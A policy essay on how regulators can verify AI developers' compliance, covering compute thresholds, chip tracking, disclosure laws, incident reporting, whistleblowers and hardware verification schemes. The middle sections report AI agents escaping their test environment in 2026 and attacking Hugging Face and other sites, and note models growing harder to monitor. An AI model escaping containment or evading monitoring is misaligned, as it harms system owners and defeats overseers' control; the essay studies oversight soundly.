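The model's test scores provide another clue, because scaling laws let researchers estimate roughly how much compute a model needed. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. However, a surprising score is poor proof of a false declaration, because the developer can say that it found a better training method. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, which is a plausible rate, two years of progress would explain an eightfold gap between the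 estimated and declared compute.

### What Iraq left out of its declarations

These checks all start from something the developer declared, as the nuclear inspectors' checks did in Iraq.

In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check its declared reactor fuel. They found no sign that any was missing. Part of Iraq's undeclared enrichment programme was in other buildings at the same site, but the inspectors' routine access covered only agreed points in declared facilities. They discovered the scale of the programme in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council required Iraq to let them look anywhere.

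In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in states that adopt it. Besides nuclear material, these states have to declare uranium mines, enrichment research, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. The IAEA can compare these declarations with one another, with satellite images and with what other states say they sold. If something doesn't fit, inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building at a site where they are already working. They can also swab surfaces for microscopic uranium particles, which are very hard to clean away.

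An AI regulator could widen its declarations in a similar way by requiring developers to list every large cluster they own or rent, every large purchase of chips, and every training run above a tenth of the threshold. Most entries would describe legal activity. But a developer hiding a run would have to leave the chips it used out of several lists or invent another use for them, and each false entry would give the regulator another chance to notice.

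The Additional Protocol's weaknesses matter for AI too. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but others can refuse, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. Even with the Protocol's powers, the IAEA often takes years to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear material, and it has reached that conclusion for only about half the states where the Protocol is in force. A developer can finish a training run in three months, and the run leaves no physical residue comparable to uranium dust.

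### Following the customers, chips and power

A large training run needs a large cluster of chips, so the regulator can look for undeclared runs by finding out who has access to such clusters. Developers that don't own enough chips have to rent them, usually from a cloud company. The law could require cloud companies to identify any customer that rents more than a certain amount of computing power, find out who owns that customer, and ask what it is doing. Banks perform similar "know your customer" checks to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report them to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

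A customer could avoid attention by renting a moderate number of chips from each of several cloud companies. This is inconvenient for pre-training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips, so developers can spread it across separate sites more easily. To detect the combined total, a regulator would need records from all the cloud companies and a way to recognise the same customer under different names.

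Cloud companies also keep workload records for billing and for monitoring their machines. These can show that a customer used tens of thousands of chips, connected by a fast network, for several weeks, which is good evidence of a training run. Multiplying the number of chips by the time they were used gives an upper limit on the run's size. More detailed records of traffic between chips can improve the estimate, though some uncertainty remains.

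Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand these records. They suggest that developers could volunteer them as proof of compliance. This would help honest developers but do little to expose dishonest ones. The records also provide no independent check on a company like Google, which trains its models in its own data centres.

Reports of chip sales would help identify developers that own their hardware. A purchase of 20,000 advanced chips is easy to notice, and some companies announce much larger ones, as Meta did when it said it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But a sales record identifies only the first buyer, who may resell the chips, rent them out or smuggle them abroad. A developer could also build up a cluster through many small purchases.

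Regulators could combine sales reports with public announcements and companies' own disclosures to map large clusters. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips in the example, so the developer with 20,000 wouldn't have had to report its cluster. Yet at 40 percent utilisation, its chips could reach the EU's threshold in about two weeks and the American threshold of 10^26 in less than five months. A useful map would have to include much smaller clusters, many of which would never train a frontier model.

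To find unreported clusters, a regulator can look for unusual electricity use or study satellite images. But the cluster in the example would draw about 28 megawatts, like many factories and ordinary data centres. A developer could also install its chips in an existing data centre, so that satellite images would show no new building. Erben and colleagues would reserve such surveillance for high-risk companies that the regulator suspects of persistent fraud, because companies and other governments may find it intrusive.

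All these methods are harder to use abroad. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to the study, and the EU can't simply send an inspector to one in Texas. Foreign developers that sell models in Europe must appoint a representative in the EU, and the Commission can ask them about training they did anywhere in the world. To check their answers, the Commission would need help from a foreign government or cloud company, and one country's records might not be enough. A Californian developer could rent chips made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia, and each government would know about only part of the arrangement.

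### How air samples exposed illegal CFC production

Scientists once detected a large breach of the Montreal Protocol without any access to the factories responsible. Under the treaty, countries had reported ending almost all production of CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, by 2010. But in 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the steady decline in the chemical's concentration in the air had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, and concluded that somebody was probably producing it again.

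These measurements suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia, but scientists couldn't use them to identify the factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies confirmed that they used CFC-11. In 2019, scientists using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. China increased its inspections, and in 2021 scientists reported that annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

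The scientists could catch this breach because CFC-11 from every factory ends up in the same atmosphere, where anyone can measure it. Even so, the first published evidence came about six years after emissions rose, and the air measurements left part of the increase unexplained. A secret training run could finish long before a regulator found comparable evidence.

Training runs don't release anything into the air that would identify them, but regulators could make a similar comparison between the number of chips manufacturers had sold and the number in declared clusters. Suppose manufacturers had sold 5 million advanced chips, and developers and cloud companies had declared 4.95 million. The missing 50,000 are only 1 percent, and breakages or bookkeeping errors could explain them. But at the rate in the earlier example, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough for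 an undeclared run above the American threshold. The comparison could reveal a large gap, and perhaps the country where the chips disappeared, but it would be much less useful for proving that nobody had a secret cluster.

### Whether compute is still the right thing to count

Finding every large training run is less useful if developers can make dangerous models without one. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that most frontier AI rules assume progress comes from ever larger pre-training runs. He cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, compared with about 15 trillion used for leading models, and reports that several developers were disappointed by their latest large runs. If progress came from other methods, more companies could reach the frontier, and regulators could no longer track progress by watching a few familiar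 companies. Writing in January 2025, Caputo acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pre-training was reaching its limits.

Post-training can improve a model with very little compute. Erben and colleagues discuss one fine-tuning step for Tülu 405B, a version of Meta's Llama. The step took about 5 × 10^20 operations, about a thousandth of one percent of the 4 × 10^25 used to train the original model. They describe the overall gain in test scores, from 58.2 to 61.2, as marginal, but warn that such techniques can greatly strengthen particular abilities. If one of those abilities were dangerous, a compute threshold would not detect the change.

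Developers can also improve results through inference, the computation a model performs when it answers a question. They can let the model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that might normally require 10^26 training operations but only 10^24 if the model used much more inference. Drawing on earlier research, the paper also lists three ways to build on existing models while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a small model, reusing its components or expanding it. A legal definition of training computation can include the computation used to train the original models, at least if regulators can trace them. If it also included extra inference after release, it would no longer be a measure of training.

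One response is to measure both. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, with a weight for each:

Score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the two weights are equal, a developer that cuts training compute a hundredfold but increases inference a hundredfold gets the same score. The score captures this trade-off well, but the amount of inference depends on how people use the model. The same model could be below the threshold for a customer who wants quick answers and above it for one who lets it work all night. Erben and colleagues consider inference by customers outside the scope of thresholds for developers, but they would count inference that forms part of training.

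Another response is to use the threshold only to decide which models to look at first. Ansari accepts that it is still useful for this, and Erben and colleagues point out that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are great enough. Designation is a good remedy for a powerful small model already on sale, but it is less help with a model that a developer keeps to itself, because the Commission first has to learn that it exists.

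The Commission can also change the threshold. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, since developers can achieve the same abilities with less compute. But a lower threshold would cover many more models, and regulators have limited staff. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at different dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so a regulator could hardly have used them to plan staffing. The higher threshold would reduce the regulator's workload, but it would exclude the model in the earlier example, which used about 6 × 10^25.

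Lawmakers could instead base coverage on the developer's size. A law could cover every company that spends more than $1 billion on AI development over three years, whatever kind of computation it pays for. A developer could not escape coverage by moving work from pre-training to post-training or inference. Its spending would also appear in accounts that financial auditors already examine, so the regulator could list the covered companies without knowing about any particular training run.

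A size threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models. If 10^25 operations cost $7 million, a company could cross the EU's compute threshold for less than one percent of that $1 billion. A size threshold would also cover some large companies whose AI products pose little risk of catastrophe. The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act reserve their heaviest duties for developers above both a compute threshold and a size threshold. Applying those duties to developers above either threshold would make the duties harder to avoid but give the regulator more companies to supervise.

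## Requiring disclosure and testing whether it is true

Once a regulator knows which developers a standard covers, it needs a truthful account of what they do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to provide a safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois copied this structure. The EU's AI Act and code of practice cover much of the same information but leave more of it unpublished.

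| Disclosure | California | New York and Illinois | EU, for developers that follow the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; changes published within 30 days | Public | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Model report | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
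| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Confidential summaries to the state | No separate summary |
| Serious incident | Confidential report within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

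The EU also makes every provider publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary lists all large publicly available datasets.

The state laws differ most clearly in their deadlines for reporting incidents. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists New York's 72-hour deadline among the law's marked departures from California's. Illinois developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

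Anyone can compare a published framework with what the developer does, while a confidential report can include details that would help an attacker or a competitor if published. But under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of developers' assessments of internal risk, and the law gives it no power to demand the assessments themselves. A developer summarises "any assessment", so if it made none, it has nothing to summarise. If a summary looked suspicious, the attorney general would have to investigate under other laws.

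### What counts as an incident

A short reporting deadline achieves little if the law covers few incidents. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or its own loss of control of a model, only if death or bodily injury results. The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", but defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a thief copied a frontier model and sold it, the developer might not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt.

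In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An attack like this can do serious damage without injuring anyone or costing $1 billion. California's reporting deadline would then apply only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue for months about whether an incident met that condition. The EU's code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them.

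The reports can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. New York uses the same list, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Neither list includes the cause or what the developer has changed since. Without those two facts, a regulator can't tell whether another incident has become less likely.

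California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, which may be long after it happens. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A developer that monitors its agents carelessly may discover incidents late or never, and so have less to report. A better rule would start the 15 days when the developer knew or should have known of the incident, and would require enough monitoring to determine when it should have known.

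The laws also make little provision for victims. Rogue agents attacked European, Australian and American websites, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Faster reporting to California would not necessarily have helped, because SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government and other state bodies but doesn't mention foreign governments or the owners of affected systems.

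Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a developer to notify the owner of any system its agents enter without permission. California has had a similar rule since 2003, which requires companies to tell residents when their personal data is stolen. The regulator could also check the developer's account against the owner's, because the owner would know when the warning arrived.

### Writing a claim that can be false

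A regulator can test a disclosure only if it says something definite. Suppose a framework contains this sentence: "We monitor our agents closely during testing and respond promptly to unusual behaviour." Almost any conduct would be consistent with it. A testable version might read:

"If an agent in a test contacts a computer that is not on the approved list, an automatic control will cut off its network access within 60 seconds. The head of security will review the event within 24 hours and sign a record of what happened. She will notify the computer's owner within 72 hours. The company will keep the network logs for five years."

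The approved list replaces the word "unusual" with a definition that doesn't depend on opinion. An inspector can find each forbidden connection in the logs, see when the control acted, and look for the signed record. The owner's server also keeps logs, which the developer can't edit. If those logs show a visit missing from the developer's records, the regulator has found both a broken promise and an incomplete record.

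Developers also have to use the same definitions, or nobody can compare their incident totals. The regulator should therefore write the definitions, even if developers choose their own limits.

Naming the head of security matters because otherwise a company can say everyone thought someone else was checking. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has applied this approach to American financial reporting since 2002 by requiring chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. SB 53 requires developers to describe their internal governance, but it doesn't require any particular person to sign the framework or the model report.

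Disclosure rules also need to set how long developers must keep records. Under SB 53, developers who redact information from published documents must keep that information for five years. The law sets no similar period for raw test results or logs, which an inspector would need most. Signatories to the EU's stricter code agree to keep their safety documentation for at least ten years after a model's release.

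Outsiders also need to know which version of a framework applied on a given day. Because California allows 30 days to publish a change, a developer could weaken a promise, release a model the next day, and publish the new wording weeks later. Until then, outsiders comparing the release with the published framework would be using the wrong text. A simple solution would be for changes to take effect only when they are published.

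### Whether developers have kept their word

The best study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers voluntary commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models and protecting the weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

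A zero in this study means a company published no evidence of keeping the commitment. Some of the 11 may have had excellent security and said nothing about it. But the public couldn't distinguish them from companies that had done nothing, which is a good reason to require evidence along with the promise.

A newer study suggests that voluntary disclosure has got worse. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average company scored about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because some of the questions and companies changed. In the 2025 index, companies revealed least about training data, training compute, and how people used their models after release.

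SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

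The Midas Project could not ask a court to decide who was right, because only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. His office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the public got no ruling on the disputed sentence. OpenAI wrote the sentence, so it seems wrong for the company to benefit from its ambiguity. A regulator could prevent this by asking developers to clarify unclear passages before a release.

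### The EU's first requests for information

The AI Office can put such questions directly to developers. Until its formal powers began in August 2026, it relied on informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says are still its first choice. But in March 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers hesitated to share information, including the training summary that the Act requires.

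The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, who represents providers in dealings with the AI Office. A legal note published by Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which can't be right because Borak (2026) had already reported on them on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post about the enforcement effort that Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, published that weekend. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

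The requests covered safety and copyright. The safety questions were about how developers secured their models, used outside evaluators, and monitored models after release. The copyright questions were about how companies complied with EU copyright rules and what data they had trained on. Mondaq reports that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor joined the informal talks. It is therefore unclear how many companies received the safety questions.

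The Commission did not publish the companies' names. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

The companies had to reply, although Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled each request "Simple request for information". In some other areas of EU law, including competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, and only a formal decision compels it to answer. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But the rules for general-purpose models make every request mandatory. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a provider "shall supply the information requested", and it remains responsible for incomplete or misleading answers even if its lawyers wrote them.

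Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The companies answered, and on Friday 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their incidents. Virkkunen gave this date to reporters in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission contacted both companies in October about the incidents. There may have been an earlier contact, but Virkkunen's statement is better evidence for the November follow-up because she spoke on the record within days of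 it. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had happened and which models had caused them. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and she said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes Commission officials as saying that both companies had told them about the summer's hacks before the news became public. The two accounts can both be true, because a developer can report its best-known incidents promptly and still leave out others.

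A regulator can estimate how many incidents are missing with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer has reported 30 incidents, and journalists and victims have independently found 20, of which the developer had reported 12. The developer therefore reported 60 percent of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, the total would be:

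30 × 20 / 12 = 50 incidents

The developer and the outsiders together know of 38, so about 12 would remain unknown to both. The estimate assumes that the developer is no more likely to report the incidents outsiders find than the ones they miss. Dramatic incidents are easier for everyone to notice, so the true total is probably higher. These numbers are invented, but the Commission could do the same calculation with its own reports once it has enough.

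Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December, or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. Any case may depend on whether the AI Act applies to models that developers are still testing. Punto Informatico cites legal experts who think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told the publication that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading is sensible policy, but the companies can reasonably argue that it stretches the law. If they win, the EU could lose its right to information about some of the most worrying incidents.

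### What employees can reveal

To make any of these requests, a regulator has to know what to ask for. An employee can tell the regulator about a test that nobody wrote up, or a training run that the company left off its list.

In 2013, for example, the blood-testing company Theranos kept an inspector away from the laboratory where it used its own unreliable machines, and she found only minor problems elsewhere. Two years later Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker, wrote to the federal regulator and described how staff had discarded inconvenient results so that the machines would pass their quality checks. Inspectors returned and found practices that put patients in immediate danger. The records of successful checks could not have revealed the machines' failures, because staff had already removed the results that showed them.

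AI developers could repeat a dangerous-capability test and keep only the best result. An employee who reported this could give an inspector the name of the test and the week it took place, which is enough to start looking in the computing logs. The employee's account wouldn't prove that it had happened, since employees can be mistaken or hold grudges.

People won't speak up if they would lose their jobs or savings for it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Under SB 53, frontier developers now may not prevent certain employees from reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so.

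SB 53 also makes retaliation cases easier to win. An employee who was dismissed, for example, has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider whether the employee's treatment would discourage others from speaking.

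Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. An internal channel can solve problems faster than an investigation, though colleagues in a small team may easily guess who complained. Illinois imposes stronger internal reporting duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

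California's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains the chips might be the first to notice an undeclared training run but fall outside this group. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law. Extending the special protections to all staff and contractors would place very little burden on honest developers.

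Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office launched a whistleblower tool and ways for the public and companies that build on others' models to file complaints. However, many of the people with the most useful information work in California. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the authorities that employees may safely contact, so an engineer in San Francisco takes a greater risk by writing to the AI Office than by writing to California's authorities.

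### Secrets and candour

Developers object that disclosure can expose trade secrets or help attackers. They have a good case for keeping some details from the public, such as the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard or the layout of a secure network, but a weaker case for keeping them from the regulator. Under SB 53, a developer decides what to redact and keeps the original, which the law does not require it to send to the state. If the state could inspect the full version, developers would be less tempted to call an embarrassing result a trade secret.

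A government office full of developers' secrets would be an attractive target for thieves. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to show reports on internal use only to staff who need them. Officials could read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices and take away only their own conclusions. This would make it harder to consult other experts, so it should be the exception.

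A more difficult objection is that reporting duties put candid developers at a disadvantage. Suppose one developer monitors all its agents and reports 40 incidents, while another barely monitors its agents and reports two. The first looks more dangerous, and its competitor may quote the figure to customers. Engineers at the careful company may then face pressure to count fewer events as incidents.

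California avoids part of this problem by publishing only anonymous, combined figures about incidents, starting in 2027. SB 53 also penalises developers for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. But a truthful report can still reveal that the developer broke its framework, which carries a penalty. Reducing penalties for companies that report their own breaches would help, provided the reduction excludes breaches that a company hid until someone else was about to reveal them.

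Regulators can also ask how much agent activity each developer monitors. Suppose one company reports 40 incidents in 10 million monitored hours and its competitor reports 2 in 100,000. The first company has 4 incidents per million hours and the second has 20, so the first appears five times safer, although the two may have given their agents tasks of very different difficulty. Developers should therefore have to report their monitoring hours along with their incidents, and the regulator should check those hours against the logs as carefully as it checks the incidents.

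## Verifying a training run from chips and records

A developer's logs are useful evidence only if the developer couldn't have rewritten them before the regulator arrived. This matters most for training runs. The developer in the earlier example admitted to using 20,000 chips but claimed that most of the computing went to failed experiments and answering customers' questions, which no power meter could disprove. A regulator who doubts this claim needs evidence from inside the data centre that the developer can't change afterwards. The developer will want to supply that evidence without revealing its model or training data.

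*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme that meets both needs in theory. (Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) The scheme assumes that a developer or government will break the rules only if it expects to look innocent. Much of the later research starts from this scheme, but nobody has built it.

### Snapshots, transcripts and a list of chips

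A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split its weights across many chips, and each chip holds and updates one piece throughout training. Shavit proposes changing the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them, so that each chip occasionally pauses and copies its piece. The pauses come at random times, because a developer that knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one.

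The developer keeps the copies, which are trade secrets, and the inspector gets only a hash of each one, a short code that a public formula calculates from the file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single number produces a completely different one. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash or make a second file that matches it.

A developer who gives an inspector the hash of a file commits to the file's contents without revealing them. If the inspector later asks for the file, only the original will match the hash. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was handed over, but not that its contents were accurate.

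To interpret a snapshot, the inspector needs the history of the run. Shavit would require developers to keep a transcript of every run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the same training from the same starting point should produce almost the same weights, so rerunning the training described in an accurate transcript should closely reproduce the weights in the snapshot.

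Repeating a whole frontier run would cost as much as the original. The inspector instead picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one in each pair, and checks that the result is close to the later one. The two won't match exactly, because chips round their results and small rounding differences add up.

The repeat takes place on a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads its files there, and the inspector learns only whether the files matched the hashes, whether the repeat worked and whether the run obeyed the rules.

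Inspectors would also examine some of the chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for tampering. A developer with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security features, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector could find.

Finally, inspectors need to know which chips exist. Shavit proposed that governments track every advanced chip from the factory through each sale and record its owner in a directory. He thought counting production would be fairly easy, because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023.

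The transcript is the weakest part of the scheme. A developer might invent a transcript of a permitted run that leads to the same weights as the forbidden one, and researchers had already fooled an early method of checking transcripts. Shavit suggests two defences. Every run would have to start from weights produced by a known random formula, which stops a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones. The developer would also hand over hashes of its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. But the second defence doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training.

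### How many chips to inspect

An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip, because finding one that took part in a forbidden run is enough to expose it. If a fraction f of the chips took part and the inspector picks n at random, the chance of picking at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a developer owns 2 million chips and used 20,000 of them, or 1 percent, in a forbidden run. If an inspector picks 300 chips at random, each pick has a 99 percent chance of missing the chips used in the run. The chance that all 300 miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the inspector catches the developer about 95 percent of the time. These odds depend on the share of chips used in the run and hardly at all on the total number.

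The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from a complete list, that the developer can't swap a chip before they arrive, and that every chip used in the run still holds evidence they can recognise. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions and on the size of the run.

| Situation | Share of listed chips with usable evidence | Chips inspected | Chance of detection |
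|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1% | 300 | 95% |
| Half the chips in the run hold no usable evidence | 0.5% | 300 | 78% |
| The run used only 2,000 chips | 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| The same small run, with more inspections | 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |
| The run used only chips missing from the list | 0% | Any number | 0% |

Shavit's formula accounts for chips that took no snapshot. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average and inspections are monthly, about 5 percent of the chips would have none, which lowers the 95 percent in the example only to 94 percent. He also found that a developer gains very little by using fewer chips for longer. If it used 10,000 chips for twice as long, each round of inspections would be less likely to find one of them, but there would be twice as many rounds.

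A snapshot taken before a training run exceeds the legal limit doesn't show a violation, so Shavit's calculation covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. To catch runs of 10^26 operations, a regulator would therefore have to set the limit at 5 × 10^25.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch any training run of 10^25 operations, anywhere in the world, with 90 percent probability within 30 days of its end. Assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips, and it doesn't seem to include the people who would investigate suspicious results.

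### What governments could use today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks. To check correctness, inspectors must confirm that declared runs happened as described and that the resulting models have the properties the rules require. To check completeness, they must confirm that known data centres did no other large runs and that no hidden data centres exist.

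The paper then identifies six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A determined state could probably get around these until researchers solve a long list of problems. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

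In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say they think existing hardware is good enough to verify some agreements, such as a joint project in which countries pool their computing power, because the members can see how the project uses it. They rate rules about what happens inside each country's own data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing purpose-built monitoring devices and building a data centre that both sides have verified.

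These estimates assume that the parties are rival states with military secrets. A national regulator has an easier job because it can order a company to keep records and punish it for refusing. An American regulator may also trust an American chipmaker's security features that a Chinese inspector would not.

### Monitoring the cables instead of the chips

Replacing the chips already in use would take years, so several designs leave them unchanged and monitor the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre. The taps hash everything that passes, and an auditor can later pick some of the hashes and demand the data that produced them.

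Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how the rest of the procedure might work. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Suppose the auditor picks hashes that cover a customer's question and the model's answer. The developer brings the question, the answer and the model into a sealed room in its own facility, where computers run the model on the question again. If the model gives a different answer, or the developer can't supply data that match the hashes, the auditor has reason to investigate.

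Neither side has to trust the other's computers, because each brings its own into the room and runs the calculation on them. A result leaves the room only if both sides' computers produce it. The parts that both sides must trust are simple, such as glass splitters, which copy a light signal and which an inspector can check under a microscope. Cankaya thinks it would be a mistake to try to design a complex chip that rival states would both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on similar devices and succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

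But a single undeclared cable would bypass the taps, so the design also needs guards, cameras and sensors for radio signals. The taps make it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the data centre without leaving a record, but they don't directly stop the computation.

Auditors also have to allow for honest errors. If they replay a million answers and ordinary faults spoil one in 10,000, they will have 100 mismatches to explain, and a real violation could be among them. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a developer that cheated could blame a malfunction, and an honest one could be accused because of a faulty memory chip.

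*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar method to fine-tuning and inference, and handles rounding with two tests. The hashes of stored data must match exactly, but the recalculated numbers need only fall within a set distance of the recorded ones. A wider tolerance causes fewer false alarms but leaves more room to cheat.

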